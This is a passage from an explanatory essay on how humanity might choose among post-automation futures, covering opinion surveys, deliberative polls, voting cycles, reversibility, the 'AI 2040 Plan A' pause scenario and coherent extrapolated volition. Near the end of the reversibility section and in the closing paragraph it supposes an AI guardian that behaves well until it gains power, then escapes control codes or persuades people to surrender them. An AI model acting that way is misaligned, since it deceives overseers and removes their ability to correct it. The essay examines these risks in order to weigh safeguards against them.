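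People's views on how to share the money are harder to reconcile. If AI automated many jobs, 57% of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents would want free public services for their community, and only 10% would choose cash. Yet 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Or respondents may have thought differently about their own community and a worldwide fund. If money were short, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need, which counts against universal payments.

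Respondents in different regions also gave different reasons for sharing AI's wealth. Overall, 46% said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, which is the argument Bernie Sanders makes, and 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. In Europe, 41% chose compensation and 39% chose shared knowledge, and in the Middle East and North Africa half chose compensation.

These regional comparisons are rough. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited people online, so a retired farmer in Indonesia, for example, had very little chance of taking part. Two thirds of the participants were under 35, and the project says the survey is not a representative poll of any country.

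### Implants and embryos

Most Americans don't want brain implants to enhance their abilities. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults from 1 to 7 November 2021 for *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Gizmodo reports that 78% would not want a chip that helped them process information faster and more accurately, and that 57% expected such chips to widen the gap between rich and poor. Pew reports that 56% thought their widespread use would be bad for society, 13% thought it would be good and 31% were unsure.

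In Pew Research Center's 2016 survey of more than 4,000 people, 66% did not want an implant and 32% did, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Americans may have grown more wary between the two surveys, but the questions also differed. In 2016, Pew first told people that doctors were developing implants for patients, then promised healthy users a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information". That may have made the idea sound more like ordinary medicine.

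Control over the device matters to people. *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reports that six in ten would consider an implant if they could turn it on and off. This is hard to reconcile with the 78% who would not want one, unless many people would find a switch reassuring but still refuse the surgery.

People distinguish between using genetic technology to prevent disease and using it to add ability. Three in four American adults support screening IVF embryos for their risk of conditions such as diabetes and depression (Center for Genetics and Society, *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*). In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 2,537 adults, 72% accepted editing an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but a majority thought that raising intelligence went too far (Lab Manager,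 *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies*). Support was weaker for editing that would only lower a baby's risk of later disease. In 2021, Pew found that as many Americans expected such editing to harm society as to benefit it.

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank that wants to ban or restrict some embryo tests, asked a different question and got a less favourable answer. Four in five of the 1,100 adults in EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) had "at least some concerns" about how people could use the technology. But someone with concerns might still plan to screen their own embryos for heart disease. The Federalist (2025) reports that most Trump voters in the poll would outlaw screening for predicted intelligence, but this finding rests on only part of an already small sample.

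Opposition to genetic enhancement extends beyond the United States. BioEdge (2025) cites a 2016 survey covering 185 countries in which 18% of respondents agreed with gene editing for intelligence. It also cites a 2017 survey of 11 countries that found little interest in any of them in editing children's memory or learning ability.

### Why the answers are hard to rely on

The wording of a poll question can greatly change the answers. One Blue Rose Research poll, described by Gizmodo, asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose help for workers. The result might have been different if the question had offered cheaper medicine instead of company profits. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the same firm of designing a report to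 find messages that help Democrats. That criticism concerns a different survey from the one in which 67% said people need jobs, and an independent survey abroad also found a preference for work.

Very general questions don't show where people disagree, because almost everyone gives the same answer. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues report in *Preliminary Survey Results* that 91% of Europeans and Americans agree that AI "requires careful management". Someone who wants a worldwide ban and someone who wants a few safety tests could both agree with that.

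Many people have hardly thought about these futures. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, carried out from 16 to 22 April 2026, in which many were still making up their minds about AI in general. People often answer survey questions even when they have no settled view. When researchers in Cincinnati asked about the "Public Affairs Act" in the 1970s, about a third of respondents gave an opinion, although no such law existed. Asking whether humanity should hand power to an AI could produce opinions with just as little basis.

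People also get used to things they once feared. A 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought making babies by IVF was against God's will. In 1978, a month after newspapers showed the first healthy IVF baby, more than 60% supported it and would consider using it, according to BioEdge. Only 6% in a recent survey called it morally wrong. Attitudes to a life without jobs might change in the same way, since unemployed people already feel better once they reach retirement age and nobody expects them to work. But adaptation doesn't prove that the early fears were mistaken, because people may come to like being looked after either because it is good or because they have forgotten what they gave up.

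Surveys also leave out most of the people who would have to live with the result. A 60-year-old respondent's grandchildren would live with a permanent handover for much longer than she would, and the grandchildren's own children can't be surveyed because they haven't been born.

### Asking again after discussion

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, deal with some of these problems. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a few days to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. The researchers then ask the same questions again. If a comparison group that did not attend gives the same answers as before, the discussion probably caused any change in the participants' answers.

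Discussing a policy can change people's views of it a lot. At America in One Room, a 2019 event in Texas with about 500 voters, support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell sharply after discussion. Such bonds are a small version of universal basic capital, so today's support for sharing AI's wealth might also weaken if people debated the cost. In 2023, Meta and Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It covered how chatbots should behave but not what should happen to people when machines can do all the work.

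Cost is one obstacle. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* puts an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and a global assembly at more than $10 million. The project's own online dialogues cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much. Participants explain their choices and vote on one another's reasons, which shows more about their views than a multiple-choice answer would. In the 2026 round, for example, 75% of Indonesian participants but only 10% of Buddhists agreed that guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence." But the published results describe what people thought on one occasion, so they don't show whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

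A deliberative poll on the four outcomes would need to ask everyone to assume that goods are abundant and human labor is no longer needed, and then explain the drawbacks of each option. People who chose guaranteed jobs would hear that machines could do the work better, and those who chose a benevolent AI ruler would be asked whether they would still want it if nobody could remove it. Researchers could test the effect of wording by describing the same outcome differently to different groups, and could ask everyone again a year later.

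Nobody can poll future people, but people today can try to speak for them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan its future as if they were living there in 2060, while other groups planned as themselves. The 2060 groups proposed more ambitious changes. But they were still guessing what their descendants would want, and guessing would be harder if those descendants might have altered minds or no work to do.

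## Ways of choosing

Surveys show what people prefer, but no procedure exists for turning those preferences into a choice this large. A society could pick an outcome now, postpone the choice, ask an AI to work out what people would want, or let different communities live in different ways. It could also go on without choosing, as every country is doing now.

### If nobody chooses

Without a deliberate choice, the outcome will depend on what companies and governments do to keep up with their rivals. Suppose two countries both want to keep human officers in command of their armies. Each knows that an AI commander would react faster and fears that the other will install one first, so both install one even though neither wanted to.

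*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes several races of this kind. Developers who want to be first may spend less on safety research and skip tests that would delay them. Countries that protect digital workers from mistreatment may lose business to countries that don't. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those are now, without defending any one political philosophy. One of their answers is that almost everyone should care more about international coordination, because its failure could be catastrophic.

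Leaving the future to competition instead of choosing it collectively has some advantages. Nobody voted for the industrial growth that made rich countries rich, and experts in 1800 would probably have planned it badly. Competition also lets people try things that a majority would reject. But under full automation, competing companies and governments would have less reason to serve people they no longer needed.

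### Choosing a goal now

Governments could sign a treaty that commits them to one of the four outcomes, or hold referendums on the choice. They could also convene a citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public studies a question for several months and makes a recommendation. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens in Ireland recommended lifting the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

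The best reason to choose soon is that people can still enforce their choice while governments need their work and taxes. But a worldwide decision would be hard to enforce even now. An assembly of 100 people chosen at random from the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The US government seems unlikely to accept the result if those four were outvoted. A treaty avoids this problem because governments join it voluntarily, but it leaves out anyone whose government doesn't represent them.

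Majorities can also contradict themselves. Suppose three equal-sized groups of voters rank a basic income, enhancement and a permanent AI guardian as follows.

| What the group most wants | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Basic income | Enhancement | Guardian |
| Greater abilities | Enhancement | Guardian | Basic income |
| Security | Guardian | Basic income | Enhancement |

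Each of these rankings is defensible. People who want greater abilities, for example, might think that unaltered humans could never govern machines, and so prefer a guardian to a basic income. Yet two thirds of voters prefer a basic income to enhancement, two thirds prefer enhancement to a guardian, and two thirds prefer a guardian to a basic income. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described circles like this in 1785. Counting only first choices produces a three-way tie, and so does awarding points for first, second and third place.

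Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore decide the result. If the organisers hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins.

In ordinary politics a circle like this does limited damage, because the losers can try again at the next election. But an outcome that nobody can undo, such as a permanent guardian, needs to win only once. Suppose the country has a basic income and holds a vote whenever a majority wants something else. Two thirds prefer a guardian, so they install one. Two thirds would then rather have enhancement, but they can no longer switch.

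Discussion makes it less likely that majority preferences will go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) studied deliberative polls and found that people's rankings tended to fit a single scale better after they had talked, most clearly on issues that had received little public attention. If voters agree that the options run from most to least human control, say, and each prefers options closer to their own favourite, these circles can't occur. This is a good argument for an assembly over a snap referendum, but people who agree on the scale can still be wrong about what life at either end of it would be like.

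### Which outcomes can people undo?

A mistake matters less if people can correct it. The table lists the four outcomes from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Outcome | Who could undo it | What they might not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Voters, while they still control the government | Shares or land that people have sold |
| Enhanced | The person concerned, for drugs and some implants; nobody, for a destructive brain scan | The original brain or genes |
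| Kept | The guardian, or people if they can still overrule it | The skills and institutions of self-government |
| Left behind or replaced | Whoever holds the wealth, while the people left behind are alive; nobody, after replacement | The people themselves |

Enhancement is the hardest option to classify by how reversible it is, because it ranges from a pill that wears off overnight to a change in an embryo's genes that its descendants will inherit. A basic income may become harder to reverse than it looks if voters gradually lose the power to change it. Still, a legislature could repeal a basic income much more easily than a population could remove an AI guardian.

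This difference can be a reason to start with the reversible outcome even when another looks better. Suppose a society scores each of the next ten decades from 0 to 10. A decade on a basic income scores 5. A decade under a permanent guardian scores 10 if the guardian is good and 0 if it is bad, and people think there is a 60% chance that it is good.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
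| Basic income for all ten decades | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| Guardian at once | 60% × 100 | 60 |
| Basic income for one decade, then the guardian only if it proves good | 5 + (60% × 90) + (40% × 45) | 77 |

If people had to decide once and for all, they should choose the guardian. But if they can find out during the first decade whether the guardian is good, they should wait. Waiting lowers the expected score for that decade from 6 to 5 but adds 18 points over the next nine decades, because people can avoid living under a bad guardian.

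The test does not have to be very accurate. If good guardians always pass, waiting is better as long as the decade exposes more than one in 18 of the bad guardians. However, a bad guardian that wants power has a strong reason to behave well until it gets it, so the decade might expose none of them, and people would have gained nothing by waiting.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if the choice stays open, so the case for it depends on whether anyone can make the wait safe. If the decade has more than about a 24% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves nothing of value, people do better to install the guardian at once, despite the 40% chance that it is bad.

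### Keeping options open

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make its own destruction very unlikely, and then spend as long as it needs on a "long reflection" about what kind of future to aim for. People would carry on with their lives in the meantime but avoid irreversible steps, such as redesigning the species.

In *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks that people have almost no idea what the best possible futures look like, so committing to one now would be a great mistake. A world without poverty or disease might seem nearly perfect to us but still contain a moral catastrophe that nobody has noticed, much as many people once saw nothing wrong with slavery. It might also achieve only a small part of what was possible.

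He illustrates the stakes with figures close to his own estimates. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster this century that would destroy nearly all the future's value, and that if it does avoid one, its future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of disaster would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Ensuring that survivors reach the best future would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

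The size of this gap depends on the 10%. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew may hit a large island by luck, but they need good navigation to find a small one. Anyone who thinks a free and comfortable life for everyone is already most of what matters believes the island is large, so they have less reason to postpone the choice. MacAskill thinks it is small and doubts that people will steer towards it by default. He concedes that nobody knows how much people can do today to improve the chances of reaching it, and calls this the strongest argument against his view.

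He would therefore aim for a society that is in a good position to choose its future, which he calls "viatopia". In such a society, the risk of catastrophe is very low, people with different moral views can flourish, and many futures remain possible. Most people could support this even if they disagree about basic income or enhancement.

But delay could also do harm. More than 60 million people die every year. If a superintelligence would soon have learned to prevent ageing, a ten-year pause could deprive hundreds of millions of people of a much longer life. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care a great deal about their own survival may want development to be fast enough to save them. A reflection lasting centuries would not help anyone alive today unless medicine advanced in the meantime.

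Somebody would also have to enforce the wait. Robin Hanson has objected that stopping everyone from making large changes would take something like a world government. Such a government might itself be hard to undo.

### A plan to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, unlike its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a prediction.

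In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the deal would work. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. Both governments would send inspectors to the few factories that can make advanced AI chips. They would also trace existing chips, using sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move them to sites that the other side can monitor. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of all chips, and calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

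The deal also needs safeguards in case the countries fall out. They would have more chips with every year of peace, so if they went back to racing, they would race faster than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the plan with five others, describes two safeguards in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips in each country could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other. Or China could build its new data centres in Canada and the United States could build its own in Mongolia, so that each could seize the other's without bombing anyone's home territory. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

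In the scenario, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and the two countries pause there. They use millions or billions of these AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones trustworthy. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend". The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold rise in two years. The countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year, so the larger figure must depend heavily on how the scenario adjusts for falling prices.

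Under Plan A, governments hand over what the plan calls the "sovereignty layer" around 2040, once experts are very sure that the AIs are fully aligned. The AIs then have the final say over things like nuclear weapons and could stop a coup, while human leaders continue to make everyday policy. The plan therefore passes through two of the four outcomes, since people first live on a share of the output and then come under a guardian with limited duties. It leaves most questions open, but after little more than ten years it settles one of the largest, which is whether to give AIs this authority. The arrangements for destroying data centres would not let people take back control of the nuclear weapons.

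Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms agreements rarely last forever. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect. The secret project would eventually catch up, and better chips and methods would one day let a small laboratory train dangerous AI. War or an engineered pandemic could strike while people waited. But these reasons are much weaker once trustworthy AIs can enforce the peace. Alexander says that if the AIs then want until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that time.

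According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, he and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if governments do, he thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

Critics object to Plan A for opposite reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of their objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, the plan would impose heavy controls to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway. Nate Soares thinks the plan would probably fail because it is not cautious enough. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press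 ahead. He would rather shut down the development of superintelligence, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades governments to do so.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the pause could hold, arguing that millions of AIs as good as top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years regardless of the schedule. Kokotajlo has a partial answer to such worries. If a hidden project with about 1% of the world's computing power could reach superintelligence in two years, the large open projects could do it in months, so anyone who expects such rapid progress should be even more worried about the present race.

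Richard Ngo, a researcher who advised on the plan, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. Ngo also thinks the plan gives too much weight to the race with China. Kokotajlo now partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should perhaps regulate its own companies before approaching China. For example, it could require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%. It might also slow China, because Chinese companies copy much of what American ones do.

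A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A Thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that much of the scenario is too "out there" to persuade politicians. Axios' *First look* reports that the scenario's authors know they face a gridlocked Congress and a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably wouldn't listen.

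Two months later, some of the people building AI were themselves asking for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned earlier that month with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

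The US government responded with voluntary measures. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September, and that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. These measures could be first steps towards something like Plan A, but none of them limits how fast anyone may train a more powerful model.

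### Asking an AI what people would want

*AI 2040 Plan A* leaves the hardest questions about values until last. In a discussion of the plan on the Alignment Forum, one of its authors says that by then people should mostly hand these questions to the AIs. He adds that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) set out an early version of this idea. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

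His proposed AI would do this for all of humanity. It would study people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act only where these improved wishes agreed.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if it predicted that people's distant future selves would love cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but it shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake. Where it couldn't predict what people would want, it would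 leave the decision to them.

This might resolve some of the disagreement in the voting example. Suppose the people who most want security prefer a guardian only because they expect a government to cut off their basic income. If the AI found that a well-designed fund would be safe, they might switch, and the circle would disappear. People who simply value security more than self-government would not switch, however much they learned.

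The best argument for the method is that nobody has to get morality right in advance. Yudkowsky calls programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else, and he thinks any short list of moral rules they wrote would leave out most of what people care about. Under his method, people's values could keep improving. If people would reject the whole arrangement on reflection, the AI would shut down or replace itself with something they preferred. He also treats the method as a starting point that people's improved wishes could completely rewrite.

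The programmers would still have to define what counts as thinking better or being a better person, and Yudkowsky admits that different definitions might lead to different final answers. The method also begins with people alive now, so animals, conscious AIs and future generations would count only as far as living people would care about them on reflection. People might still agree on little even after their wishes were improved. In that case, the AI should do very little, which is safe but doesn't settle the original choice.

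Checking the answer would be harder still. Yudkowsky says that a person acting for a friend should never go far beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at predicting one another and too eager to interfere for others' good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand. An AI might predict people much better, but the people it governed would have no evidence of that except the AI's own claim.

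Yudkowsky warned that the problem might be impossible or badly defined, and he also wrote in the paper that he might abandon the idea within a year. No one knows how to build it, so it is best read as a description of what a good answer would look like.

### Letting communities differ

The three groups of voters might not need a single answer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Henry Ford, and says he thinks no one kind of life could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which people can form any community they like, however strict or strange, as long as nobody has to join and anyone may leave.

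If each community chose for itself, one could live on a basic income, another could enhance its members, and a third could put itself under a guardian. Each group would get its first choice without outvoting the others. People could also learn from one another's experience, which is more reliable than predicting what a way of life would be like. If a community failed, its members would move to others, and the rest of humanity would not fail with it.

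Nozick wanted only a minimal state to keep the peace. In a world with superintelligence, an AI like Alexander's Night Watchman might do this job. Yudkowsky had a similar hope when speculating about life under his own system, which was that it would set few enough background rules for everyone to learn and leave people to run their own lives.

This framework depends mostly on the right to leave, which is weaker than it sounds. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country but to enter only their own. Even in the European Union, where citizens can move between member states, those who stay in another state for more than three months generally need a job or enough money to support themselves. A dividend that people kept when they moved between communities would help, as would a rule that at least one community must always accept newcomers.

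Children are a harder case. A child who grows up in a closed community may never hear about the alternatives, and if parents alter their child's genes, she cannot opt out of the changes. The framework would need rules about what parents and communities may do to children, but every rule would prevent some group from living exactly as it wished.

Communities would also affect one another. Alexander points out that if two countries started out equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times larger after a decade. An enhanced community could outgrow an unenhanced one in the same way, then buy its land or ignore its borders. A community that built its own superintelligence could threaten all the others.

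Besides breaking up fights, the guardian would therefore have to inspect every community for dangerous AI, protect weak communities from strong ones, and make sure that nobody was holding members against their will. An AI able to do all this could also take over every community, and nobody could move out of its reach. The communities could try to keep control by holding codes that the guardian's chips needed to run, as rival countries would under Plan A. But they would have to agree on when to withhold the codes, and a superintelligence might find a way to do without them or persuade the people holding them to give them up.
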